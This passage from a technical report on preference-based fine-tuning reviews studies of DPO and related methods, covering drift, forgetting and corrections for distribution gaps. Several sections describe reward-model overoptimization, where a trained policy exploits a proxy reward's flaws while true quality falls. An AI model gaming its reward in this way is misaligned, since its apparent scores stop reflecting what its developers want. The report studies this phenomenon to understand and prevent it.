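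In a small additional test, Zhang and colleagues compared offline and online DPO on the Danish tasks. Offline training gained about 0.6 points and held the gain, while online training stayed within 0.2 points of the starting score. In the T5 experiments, by contrast, online training did better. Zhang and colleagues suggest that an online learner exploits the biases of an outside reward model as the learner's answers change, whereas the labels in an offline dataset are fixed in advance. The test is only suggestive because it covered one language and one online method.

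### What changed along with the distance

None of these studies measured the distance between the target policy and the data, so we can only infer whether it grew or shrank from who wrote the responses, as in this table.

| Change in the data | Distance from target to data | Data-model mismatch | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online responses in random order | Same for a given target | Higher | IPO's target no longer moves |
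| Both responses from the final online policy | Probably smaller | Higher | Better responses, less contrast |
| UltraFeedback in place of own responses | Probably smaller for weak models, larger for Llama-3 | Higher | Quality, contrast, answer length |
| Half UltraFeedback, half own responses | Unclear | Higher than with own responses alone | Quality and variety |
| Opening tokens from Qwen | Probably smaller | Slightly higher | Quality, temperature, tuning |
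| Responses from aya-3B | Probably larger | Higher | Lower quality, less variety |

Each of these studies used the same starting model for all its data sources, and none was designed to vary the third gap, between the target and the reference policy. That gap could still differ between runs in the T5 experiments, because the offline runs used several values of $\beta$ and IPO's target depends on the data.

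Distance and quality are hard to separate even in principle, because the reward defines the target. At a small $\beta$, the target mostly gives the best responses, so a source of better responses will usually be closer to it, but this may not hold at a large $\beta$. In the harder email example, the stronger model's data had a mean reward of 1.7, compared with 0.10 for the reference policy's data, and were much closer to the target at $\beta = 0.25$. At $\beta = 1$, the reference policy's data were closer. The KL divergence from the target was 0.10 to the reference policy's data and 0.67 to the stronger model's.

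Sun and colleagues used $\beta = 0.01$, so their targets may have been far from the starting models. If so, target-data distance could explain their results, with Phi-2's own answers far from its target and UltraFeedback's closer. Response quality could explain them equally well. Varying $\beta$ with the same two datasets could separate the two explanations, because $\beta$ affects the distance but not the quality of the responses. None of these studies reports such a test. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that the quality of the winning response is the main influence on DPO's results.

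Answer length also complicates the comparison. Training on UltraFeedback more than doubled the average length of Zephyr's answers, while training on its own responses lengthened them by about half. In the second round, Zephyr's own responses led to a score four points higher than Llama-3's did after correcting for length, but the two were level without the correction, at 36.9 and 37.0. Llama-3's answers became shorter after a round on UltraFeedback, and its win rate rose from 24.6 to 27.7 with the correction but fell from 24.5 to 22.9 without it.

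## Observed correlations between distance and loss of quality

Most studies that relate a distance to an outcome across many training runs measure drift, the distance between the reference policy and the trained model. A developer can measure a run's drift only after the run, and so can use it to help explain a failure but not to predict one before training starts. These studies rarely measure the distance between the target policy and the offline data, partly because that distance depends on the true reward, which is unknown.

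### Reward plotted against drift

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, plotted the curves that later work builds on, using methods with a separate reward model. They replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters so that they could measure the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimized a policy against each smaller model, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-$n$, which samples $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

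As the policy moved away from its starting point, the gold reward rose, peaked and fell, while the small model's score kept rising. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})}$, two formulas fit the gold reward well:

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Setting the derivative to zero gives a peak at $d = e^{a/b-1}$ for reinforcement learning and at $d = a/(2b)$ for best-of-$n$. The reinforcement learning peak is very sensitive to the constants. With $a = 1$, for example, it falls at a KL divergence of 20 when $b = 0.4$ and 7.4 when $b = 0.5$. A small error in the fitted curve can therefore move the predicted peak a long way.

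Gao and colleagues found that the constants changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, so they could predict the peak gold reward for different sizes. The effect of dataset size was less regular, and reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Policy size had little effect on the drift at which gold reward peaked, which was almost the same for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters.

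"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" chose its best-of-$n$ formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, a KL divergence of about 6, and then tested the formula's predictions up to $n = 60{,}000$, a divergence of about 10. Best-of-$n$ is a special case because its KL divergence can be calculated from $n$ alone, as $\log n - (n-1)/n$, and nobody has such a formula for a model in training.

Reinforcement learning also needed far more drift than best-of-$n$, both to raise the gold reward and to lower it. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing how much different methods have optimized. A policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which adds drift without changing quality, and a small, targeted change can greatly alter its behaviour.

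### The same hump in offline training

DPO fits no separate reward model, so it was unclear whether it would show the same pattern. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, using 92,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters for one pass through the data with DPO, IPO and SLiC, trying seven values of $\beta$ for each method. They used GPT-4 to estimate how often the models' summaries were better than those in the dataset.

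Win rates again rose with drift and then fell. Most of the loosely constrained runs (small $\beta$) did best within the first quarter of the pass through the data, then got worse as drift kept growing. At a batch size of 128, that quarter is about 180 updates, and the learning rate was still warming up for the first 150.

The reinforcement learning formula from Gao and colleagues, with win rates in place of gold reward, fit the data with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. A quadratic curve in $d$ fit about as well, so the results support a rise and then a fall in win rate but don't favour the formula over that curve. At the same $\beta$, the smallest model drifted much further than the larger ones, and its win rate began to fall almost at once. IPO generally drifted less than DPO, and with the largest model its win rate fell little or not at all.

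Drift predicted win rates better than the metrics developers usually watch during training. For DPO and SLiC, neither the loss nor the accuracy on preference pairs was clearly related to win rate. For IPO, accuracy was weakly related to win rate, but the relation disappeared when Rafailov and colleagues compared models of the same size.

These runs also provide indirect evidence about the target-data distance. The dataset was the same throughout, and lowering $\beta$ moves the target away from both the reference policy and the data, so the worse final results at small $\beta$ are what we would expect if a distant target reduced quality. But $\beta$ also changes how far the loss pushes each pair apart. To match a label with 95 percent certainty, DPO has to bring the difference between the two log ratios to about 30 at $\beta = 0.1$ and about 300 at $\beta = 0.01$. The target and the data are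 also fixed during a run, so the distance between them can't explain why quality peaked after a quarter of the pass. At most, it could predict which runs will decline.

Rafailov and colleagues repeated the analysis with another measure, how much less likely held-out winning summaries had become under the model. They had first fine-tuned the reference policy on the same dataset, so this measure approximates $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi_\theta)$. It is also the growth in data-model mismatch. Win rates again rose and then fell as the measure increased, so we can't determine from this experiment whether drift or mismatch is the better predictor. The initial rise means that some growth in mismatch came with improvement.

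### Drift as a predictor of forgetting

A model can do well on the task it was trained for and still lose older skills. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld et al.) looked for a measure that would predict this loss. It compared variants of a small digit network trained with 15 learning rates, two learning-rate schedules and one or two passes through the data. Each method contributed about 500 data points, including checkpoints saved during training.

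The best predictor of forgetting was $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi)$ on inputs from the new task, which a developer can compute without data from the old task. A quadratic curve in this quantity accounted for 96 percent of the variation in forgetting ($R^2 = 0.96$). The table compares it with other measures in the same setting.

| Measure of change | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi)$ | 0.96 |
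| $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$ | 0.93 |
| Total variation between outputs | 0.80 |
| Euclidean distance between outputs | 0.56 |
| Change in weights, three measures | 0.34–0.58 |
| Change in internal activations, two measures | 0.52–0.55 |

An $R^2$ measures how well a curve fits completed runs. Shenfeld and colleagues went a little further by training on two different sets of arbitrary labels, and both sets of runs fell on the same curve. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on mathematics, science questions or tool use, the $R^2$ was 0.71. They attributed the weaker fit to noise in estimating both the KL divergence and accuracy.

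Chen and colleagues found a looser relation in *Retaining by Doing*, using the same KL direction. They trained two small models on three tasks with three methods and recorded the average drop in accuracy on other tasks, in percentage points. Each cell below gives the KL divergence, then the drop.

| Model and training task | Supervised, own correct answers | Supervised, larger model's answers | Reinforcement learning |
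|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, following instructions | 52.4 / 6.9 | 61.1 / 26.2 | 2.6 / 1.6 |
| Llama 1B, general knowledge | 39.3 / 34.6 | 48.4 / 28.9 | 4.1 / 0.3 |
| Llama 1B, arithmetic | 796.7 / 25.3 | 1,254.7 / 24.2 | 70.6 / −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, following instructions | 25.0 / 3.0 | 47.8 / 6.2 | 1.5 / 0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, general knowledge | 3.0 / 14.0 | 9.2 / 11.9 | 0.4 / 0.5 |
| Qwen 1.5B, arithmetic | 896.1 / 19.5 | 846.6 / 29.5 | 34.9 / 0.9 |

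The correlation between drift and forgetting over these 18 runs is 0.52, so a straight line accounts for about 27 percent of the variation. In every row, the reinforcement learning run drifted least and forgot least, as Shenfeld and colleagues would predict. But in four of the six rows, the supervised run that drifted further forgot less than the other supervised run. Without reinforcement learning, the correlation falls to 0.37, and 12 runs are too few to distinguish that from zero. Much of the overall correlation comes from the difference between reinforcement learning and supervised training.

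Comparisons between tasks are even less reliable. On general knowledge, Qwen lost 14.0 points at a KL divergence of 3.0, while on arithmetic it lost only 0.9 points at a KL divergence of 34.9. Every method drifted much further on arithmetic than on the other tasks, so a given KL value doesn't seem to mean the same thing across tasks. The 0.96 figure comes from a single task, so this problem doesn't affect it.

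Later results are just as mixed. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) fine-tuned several models on school mathematics with gentler and more aggressive settings. Safety and helpfulness scores fell as drift grew, and helpfulness dropped consistently from a KL divergence of about 0.3 per token. That is 60 over a 200-token response, so per-token and per-response thresholds can't be compared directly. Larger models lost less at the same drift. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026), which taught models new facts from documents, reports a moderate positive correlation on one dataset and often a negative one on another. Neither result is strong evidence, because there are only six points for each model and dataset.

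### Dataset measures in offline reinforcement learning

Researchers in offline reinforcement learning have tried something closer to a forecast by measuring the dataset instead of the trained policy. *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Schweighofer et al., 2021) uses two such measures. Trajectory quality is the average return of the recorded episodes, rescaled to be comparable across environments. State-action coverage is the number of distinct pairs of situation and action in the data, divided by the number in a reference dataset of the same size.

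One study included 6,750 training runs in six environments. Deep Q-networks (DQN), which estimate the value of every action and don't avoid unfamiliar ones, needed data with high coverage to find a good policy. Algorithms that keep the policy near the data did well when either the quality or the coverage of the data was high. Plain imitation was competitive with the best algorithms when data quality was high.

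*The Impact of Data Distribution on Q-learning with Function Approximation* (2021) found that DQN could not learn reliably from high-reward data with narrow coverage, but improved substantially with broader data. CQL, a pessimistic method, gained little from the broader data. This agrees with the theory of pessimism, under which a cautious learner can manage with less coverage. The measure that predicts success therefore depends on the algorithm.

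The relative importance of data coverage and quality also depends on the problem. In games with very many players, *Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games* (2024) found that coverage correlated strongly with performance and quality only weakly, except for expert or entirely random data. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) reports that coverage mattered more than quality in job scheduling. It attributes this to two special features of the task, a reward at every step that exactly matches the final goal and schedules that all have the same number of steps.

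Neither measure captures the distance between the target policy and the data, because neither depends on where the best policy would go. A dataset can contain many different actions but few close to those the best policy would take. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* therefore adds a third measure, which is how densely the data cover the situations a good policy visits. Of the three, this is the closest to the distance between the target policy and the data.

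This form of coverage would be of little use for preference data because long responses are almost never identical. Nearly every response would count as distinct, so all datasets of the same size would get about the same score. Trajectory quality, however, has a simple counterpart, the mean reward of the responses.

### What the correlations leave open

Drift and loss of quality may share a common cause. Gao and colleagues report that without a KL penalty, drift grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so within one run, anything that gets worse with time will correlate with drift. The learning rate is another possible cause. When Chen and colleagues trained models on their own correct answers, a high learning rate gave better results on the new task, but often with severe forgetting. A rate ten times lower reduced the forgetting but never reached the same performance,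 even with more passes through the data.

Two experiments suggest that drift itself affects quality. Gao and colleagues varied the strength of the KL penalty, which changes how many steps a run takes to reach a given drift, and found that the gold reward depended only on the drift reached. They warn that this result may be sensitive to other training settings. Shenfeld and colleagues reduced drift by choosing different correct labels, and the network forgot less. However, penalizing drift doesn't always preserve quality. In *Updating Parametric Knowledge*, fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on invented news stories lowered its instruction-following score from 85.3 to 68.1, and adding a KL penalty lowered it further, to 64.9.

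The choice of KL direction can also change which of two models seems to have moved further from the reference policy. In the harder email example, the reference policy gives the plain apology 9.9 percent of the time and the dated one 0.1 percent. Suppose one trained model gives the plain apology only once in a million responses and replaces the rest with brush-offs, while a second model gives the dated apology 10 percent of the time and reduces the other two responses in proportion.

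| Trained model | $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$ | $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no plain apologies | 0.10 | 1.04 |
| Dated apology 10 percent of the time | 0.37 | 0.10 |

Gao and colleagues use the first direction, a natural choice for studying how a policy exploits a reward model. Shenfeld and colleagues use the second, which is suited to studying forgetting because it reacts strongly to responses that the model has stopped giving. The two studies therefore measure different distances, so a safe limit from one doesn't carry over to the other.

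Two models can also drift equally far from the reference policy, measured by KL divergence in both directions, with opposite results. Suppose the reference policy gives a dated apology once in a thousand responses and insults the professor equally often, and that an insult has a reward of $-3$. If one model gives the dated apology half the time and another gives the insult half the time, both have a KL divergence from the reference of 2.76 in one direction and 0.69 in the other, but their mean rewards are 1.55 and $-1.45$. Tang and colleagues found a milder version of this in practice, where their online learner generally had a higher win rate than their offline learner at the same drift.

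Because the KL divergence between outputs doesn't fully predict forgetting, *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) measures how much fine-tuning degrades particular circuits in the network. In a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model learning to answer science questions, supervised training damaged the circuits more than reinforcement learning and caused more forgetting. For robot models, *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found that on-policy reinforcement learning prevented forgetting only when combined with a large pretrained model and LoRA, a technique that trains just a small set of added weights.

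### What a forecast would require

To forecast failure, a developer would have to compute the distance before the first update, using the data, the reference policy, a reward model and $\beta$. The developer would also have to set a threshold in advance, state which kind of failure to expect above it, and test this rule on new models and datasets. To be useful, the rule would have to predict failure better than simple predictors such as $\beta$, the learning rate and dataset size.

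A developer could try to predict quality loss by first predicting drift. A run that reaches its target drifts by $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which reweighting can estimate when the distance is small. The developer could then read the expected quality loss off a curve fitted to earlier runs. But in the runs by Rafailov and colleagues, quality declined at different points depending on model size and loss function, so the developer would need a curve from very similar runs and would have to assume that training reaches the target.

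Chen and colleagues ran a simulation that varied a distance known before training. They moved the peak for the new task 4, 5 and 6 units away from the policy's nearest existing peak, and the policy trained with reinforcement learning began to forget as the distance grew. The simulation uses bell curves on a line, so it can't provide a distance threshold for a language model.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, come closer to a practical rule. They ask how much drift a preference dataset can support, given only its number of comparisons $M$. In their model, each response has an independent reward drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of all responses are suitable for any given prompt. They prove that a policy with a drift of at most $K$ can gain no more than

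$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

over the reference policy's mean reward. The first limit applies because a policy close to the reference can't concentrate on the best responses. The second applies because the labels mention at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt, and even the best of $m$ random draws from a bell curve is only about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the mean.

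The permitted KL divergence should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so 500 times as much data adds only about 6 to it. Chatterjee and Diaconis's result on importance sampling similarly implies that $n$ draws can support a distance of about $\log n$.

To test the theory, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and trained smaller reward models on datasets of ten sizes, with the number of comparisons $M$ ranging from 600 to 300,000. For each smaller model, they applied best-of-$n$ with $n$ up to 8,192 and recorded the highest gold reward. A curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted these peaks with an $R^2$ of 0.992, compared with 0.990 for $\log M$ and 0.571 for $M$. This is good evidence that the peak reward grows slowly with $M$, but the exact shape of the curve is less certain. Larger reward models, noisy labels and a second way of optimizing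 the reward gave similar results.

These fits concern the height of the peak. The experimenters found each peak by checking the gold reward, which a developer doesn't have, so the fits don't show that the formula can predict where to stop. The constant $p$ is also unknown for real data, and changing it from 1 to 0.01 lowers the budget by about 4.6. The proof limits the gain from further drift but doesn't show that quality will fall. Both optimization methods selected or reweighted responses from the reference policy, and Aouad and colleagues leave tests with policy training to future work.

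The rule's drift budget also doesn't depend on where the comparisons lie. In the email example, the budget would be the same for 1,000 pairs from the reference policy as for 1,000 pairs from the stronger model, although the stronger model's pairs lie much closer to the target at $\beta = 0.25$.

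## Methods that correct for the distance, taken as tests

If distance makes offline training fail, then a method that shortens the distance, or gives less weight to distant data, should prevent some failures when everything else stays the same. Several groups have built methods to correct for a gap between distributions and compared them with DPO. But they don't all mean the same gap, and some of their methods leave the distance from the target to the data unchanged or even increase it.

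### A penalty on fresh samples

DPO can move probability to responses outside the data without any change in its loss. Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO), from Song and colleagues, adds a penalty for doing so:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{HyPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The first term uses the offline pairs. The second uses two new, unlabeled responses that the model generates for each prompt. The update lowers the probability of the response with the larger $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ relative to the probability of the other.

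The main test used TL;DR, a dataset of summaries of Reddit posts, with $\beta = 0.05$ and one pass through the data. GPT-4 judged the summaries. The table gives means over three runs, with standard deviations for the win rates.

| Model | Method | Win rate | Drift, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2 ± 2.5 | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4 ± 2.4 | 27.1 |
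| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4 ± 0.4 | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5 ± 1.9 | 49.0 |

The gain is clear for the larger model and about two standard errors for the smaller one. Because the fresh samples have no labels, HyPO can't have learned anything more about which summaries people prefer. The comparison is therefore a fairly clean test of drift, but a weak test of the target-data distance, since both methods used the same preference data.

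The main alternative explanation is stronger regularization in general. The penalty pulls the policy towards the reference, as a larger $\beta$ would, and the comparison includes only one value of $\beta$. However, the penalty was very weak, since with $\lambda = 0.0001$ a divergence of 69 adds only 0.007 to a loss that starts at 0.69. The penalty probably cut drift so much because a lot of DPO's drift does not reduce the DPO loss, and a larger $\beta$ would not penalize that part directly.

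Song and colleagues also trained the larger model for five passes and found that it drifted less with HyPO than with DPO. They report only drift for this test, so it doesn't show whether quality was maintained.

They then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback, updating only its last four layers. The length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 26.0 before training, 28.4 after DPO and 30.7 after HyPO. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions that GPT-4 scores out of 10, DPO lowered the average from 8.10 to 7.75 and HyPO left it at 8.09. But this version of HyPO also penalized length, so we can't tell whether the length penalty or the log-ratio penalty helped. The length penalty was 0.02 per token, so a 500-token answer incurred the same penalty as a log ratio of 10.

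### A target closer to the reference

χPO, whose guarantee requires coverage of only one comparison policy, changes what training aims at. Huang and colleagues illustrate the benefit with four responses. The reference policy gives a fair response half the time and a worthless one nearly all the rest of the time. It gives each of two others once in 2,000 responses, and one of these is excellent while the other is worthless.

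About one in seven datasets of 1,000 pairs will contain neither rare response. Suppose the learner then mistakes the worthless rare response for the excellent one. At $\beta = 0.05$, DPO's policy gives that response 96 percent of the time and χPO's gives it 0.5 percent. The reward error is the same in both cases, but χPO limits how much more likely a rare response can become.

Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on TL;DR with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and GPT-4o as the judge. Both methods used the same learning rate. The table gives win rates with standard errors over three runs.

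| $\beta$ | Passes through the data | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8 ± 2.1 | 56.5 ± 1.3 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 50.3 ± 0.8 | 56.1 ± 0.6 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0 ± 0.7 | 48.0 ± 1.6 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7 ± 3.9 | 50.6 ± 1.6 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 3.4 ± 1.5 | 52.8 ± 2.3 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5 ± 0.2 | 51.6 ± 0.8 |

χPO was far less sensitive to weak regularization and long training. At each method's best setting, though, there was almost no difference.

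The same $\beta$ also puts the two methods' targets at very different distances from the reference policy. In the harder email example, DPO's target gives the dated apology half the time at $\beta = 0.39$, while χPO's target does so only at $\beta = 0.004$. So at $\beta = 0.005$, DPO's target was probably much further from the reference policy than χPO's. The result fits the idea that a distant target is harmful, but so does DPO's own fall from 55.8 to 14.7 as $\beta$ decreased. That fall could have other causes, because $\beta$ also determines how far the loss pushes each pair apart.

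Two patterns in the table don't fit the idea that distance predicts failure. At $\beta = 0.05$, DPO lost almost 18 points between one pass and four, although the target policy doesn't change with the length of training. After four passes, χPO did slightly better with the smaller $\beta$, even though a smaller $\beta$ makes its target more distant.

### Weighting pairs by the current model

Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *WPO*, object that DPO weights all preference pairs equally, whether or not the current model would produce such responses. They imagine sampling pairs from that model, keeping only those also in the dataset, and running DPO on them. Each pair would then appear in proportion to the product of its two responses' probabilities under that model, so Weighted Preference Optimization (WPO) multiplies the pair's loss by a weight based on that product.

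The raw product would be tiny and vary enormously between pairs, so WPO uses the consistency weight from the experiment with borrowed opening words. This weight averages over tokens and corrects for the model's confidence. Without the confidence correction, WPO's gain over DPO on AlpacaEval 2.0 fell from 3.8 points to 1.4.

Zhou and colleagues say that WPO addresses a gap between the data and the "target policy", but they mean the model being trained. In this report's terms, WPO acts on data-model mismatch, and it can increase the target-data distance. In the email example, half of the stronger model's responses are dated apologies. Weighting the responses by the reference policy's full probabilities reduces dated apologies to 0.2 percent of the data and raises the KL divergence from the target at $\beta = 0.25$ from 0.55 to 6.0. WPO's actual weights shift the data in the same direction but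 by less, because they are much flatter. For example, a 50-token response with a probability of one in a thousand has a mean token probability of 0.87.

If target-data distance were the main cause of failure, WPO should therefore do harm when stronger models wrote the data, but it helped. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, averaged over five runs. The fine-tuned Mistral model started at 9.5 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct at 26.0.

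| Data | Mistral 7B, DPO | Mistral 7B, WPO | Llama-3 8B, DPO | Llama-3 8B, WPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 20.6 | 24.4 | 28.2 | 33.8 |
| Own answers and GPT-4 Turbo's | 37.9 | 42.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |

The same weights raised IPO's score on UltraFeedback from 25.0 to 29.4 but hardly changed SimPO's.

Weights below 1 also shrink the updates, so WPO might do better simply because it trains more slowly. Further experiments make that unlikely to be the whole explanation. When Zhou and colleagues trained Mistral for five passes, DPO's score fell sharply after the second pass while WPO's stayed steady. DPO's best score was still below WPO's, so stopping DPO early would not have closed the gap.

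Weighting each pair by only its losing response worked about as well as full WPO, while weighting by only the winning response did worse than plain DPO in most settings. This is the most informative control in these studies because both versions shrink the updates, so smaller updates alone don't seem to explain WPO's gains. Mismatch seems to matter mainly for the responses that training pushes down. Similarly, in the email example, training on pairs of good apologies left the brush-off untouched because lowering the probability of a response the model never gives achieves little.

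The improvement in chat came with lower accuracy on school mathematics problems. With UltraFeedback, Llama's accuracy on these problems was 74.7 percent after DPO and 72.0 percent after WPO. With the mixed data, it was 75.1 percent after DPO and 66.7 percent after WPO.

### Importance sampling during training

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, start from how DPO holds the model near the reference. Let $\rho$ be the difference between the two log ratios in the DPO loss. Near the start of training, where $\rho$ is small,

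$$-\log\sigma(\beta\rho) \approx \log 2 - \frac{\beta}{2}\rho + \frac{\beta^2}{8}\rho^2.$$

The middle term separates the winner from the loser, and the squared term limits the change. If the pairs come from the current model, the average gradient of the squared term points in the same direction as the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$, so the squared term penalizes drift from the reference policy. With offline pairs, it stops doing so as the model moves away from that policy. In a small example with four responses, Nguyen and colleagues found that the two gradients could point in opposing directions at small $\beta$.

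Their correction multiplies the loss for each pair by

$$w = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}\cdot\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}.$$

If the reference policy generated the data and can produce every response the current model can, the weighted average equals the loss on new pairs sampled from the current model. The method therefore estimates an online objective without generating new responses.

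The weight has high variance because small differences per token compound. For a pair of 50-token responses, the weight is 131 if the model gives every token 5 percent more probability than the reference does, and 0.006 if it gives every token 5 percent less. Nguyen and colleagues therefore cap the weight, although their printed formula takes a maximum where their text describes an upper limit. A low cap makes training more stable but biases the estimate, because it underweights the pairs the current model favours most. In their tests, a cap of about 2.7 gave the highest win rate, around 92 percent, but also the most drift.

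The experiments trained Llama-3.2-3B on TL;DR for two passes, using a separate reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. At $\beta = 0.01$, DPO and most of the other methods peaked after 30 to 40 percent of the data and then declined. The weighted version kept improving or levelled off, and its KL divergence stopped rising at about 30. χPO also avoided the decline.

Nguyen and colleagues compare the effect to early stopping. The average ratio $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ on the data falls during training, so more pairs get weights near zero and the updates shrink. A smaller learning rate late in training might have much the same effect. But early stopping can't easily explain the result at $\beta = 0.1$, where the weighted version drifted further than the other methods and still had a higher win rate.

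The weights don't correct for who wrote the data. The formula divides by the reference policy's probability when it should divide by the source's, so every weight equals 1 at the first update, even for responses that are very unlikely under the model. The weighted loss therefore doesn't equal the online loss on UltraFeedback, whose responses came from other models. Reweighting also can't add responses that the dataset lacks.

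Results at the usual setting of $\beta = 0.05$ were less dramatic. The first column of scores is for Anthropic's dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness, and the other two are for models trained on UltraFeedback.

| Method | Anthropic dialogues, GPT-4 win rate | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.1 | 5.8 | 5.39 |
| χPO | 67.2 | 6.9 | 5.09 |
| DPO with importance weights | 74.0 | 6.3 | 5.44 |

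The AlpacaEval scores have standard errors of about 0.8, so those differences could be due to chance. χPO did worse than DPO on the dialogues, which suggests that its protection against extreme settings can worsen its results at ordinary ones.

### Fresh labels in rounds

Training in repeated rounds replaces the data themselves. Kim and colleagues analyse a simple version in which each round runs DPO on a fresh batch of $n$ labelled pairs from the current policy. The loss keeps the original reference policy in every round, so the target stays the same.

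Their coverage improvement principle is that, with a large enough batch, each update brings the policy into a smaller region around the target, where every policy covers the target better. The next batch is then more informative. Let $r_k$ be the distance between the learned and target parameters after round $k$, and let $C(r)$ be the worst feature-level coverage of the target by any policy within distance $r$ of it. They prove that, with high probability,

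$$r_{k+1}^2 \lesssim \frac{A\,C(r_k)}{n},$$

where $A$ collects factors such as the number of features and the range of the rewards.

The guarantee requires $n$ to exceed roughly $A\,C(R)$, where $R$ bounds the initial distance. The harder email example shows why. A first batch of 50 pairs has a 90 percent chance of containing no dated apology, in which case the learner would have no direct evidence for producing more of them. A batch of 1,000 pairs contains two on average. Even if the learner then estimates the reward of a dated apology as 2 instead of 3, the next batch at $\beta = 0.25$ will contain about 640 dated apologies.

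Above the threshold, the error falls by a constant factor each round until it reaches a floor that depends on the batch size. To reach an error of $\varepsilon$ in the parameters, an offline learner may need on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ pairs, by the lower bound described earlier. The on-policy learner needs about

$$\max\left\{\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\; C\log\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\right\}.$$

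With $C = 10^6$, $R = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and ignoring constants, that is 100 million pairs offline and about 5 million on-policy. Halving $\varepsilon$ raises the offline figure to 400 million but adds less than a million to the on-policy figure. The logarithm applies only to the pairs needed to make up for poor coverage, so at very high accuracy the ordinary $1/\varepsilon^2$ term dominates.

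Under a slightly stronger assumption about how fast $C(r)$ grows, the batches can shrink from round to round before one large final batch. Kim and colleagues therefore suggest that developers collect the most labels early, when coverage is poor, and at the end, when they want precision.

The theory assumes that the policy can represent the target and that the labels reflect people's true preferences. If a reward model supplies the labels, the process converges to the reward model's preferences, no matter how good the coverage becomes.

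Kim and colleagues also designed a sampler that needs only two rounds. Half of each batch comes from the current policy and half from a fixed distribution, chosen before training so that the labels determine the reward of every possible response. The first round produces a policy that covers the target policy's responses well, and the second makes the policy accurate on those responses. The number of pairs needed no longer depends on the starting model's coverage. But computing the fixed distribution requires knowing the features of every response to every prompt, which is unrealistic for a language model.

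This fixed half does not have to resemble the target. If the reward in the email example depends on one feature with values 0, 1 and 3, the best design compares brush-offs with dated apologies in equal numbers and leaves out plain apologies. The KL divergence from the target to those data is infinite, as in the linear example from Song and colleagues, but feature-level coverage is excellent, at 0.08 for $\beta = 0.25$.

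In experiments on language-model alignment, Kim and colleagues found that on-policy DPO beat off-policy DPO and improved steadily from round to round. The same was true of their on-policy versions of reward distillation, which trains the policy to match differences between a reward model's scores. Some existing methods got worse over successive rounds.

One possible reason, based on their analysis, is that some methods use the previous round's model as the new reference. Each round then multiplies the policy by another factor of $\exp(r/\beta)$, so $K$ rounds aim at the same policy as a single round with $\beta/K$. Resetting the reference therefore moves the target away from the data, even as the developer tries to bring the data closer. In the email example, four rounds at $\beta = 1$ would raise the probability of the dated apology from 0.1 percent to 96 percent, compared with 1.7 percent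 under the fixed target.

Training in rounds acts most directly on the target-data distance of all these methods. It is also the hardest to interpret as a test, because fresh batches also reduce data-model mismatch and usually contain better responses. The two-round sampler could help separate these effects, since half of its data come from neither the model nor the target.

### Larger gaps and larger gains

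If distance predicts failure, correcting for it should help most in runs where the distance was large before training. A correction that improved every run by the same amount would not show which runs would have failed without it.

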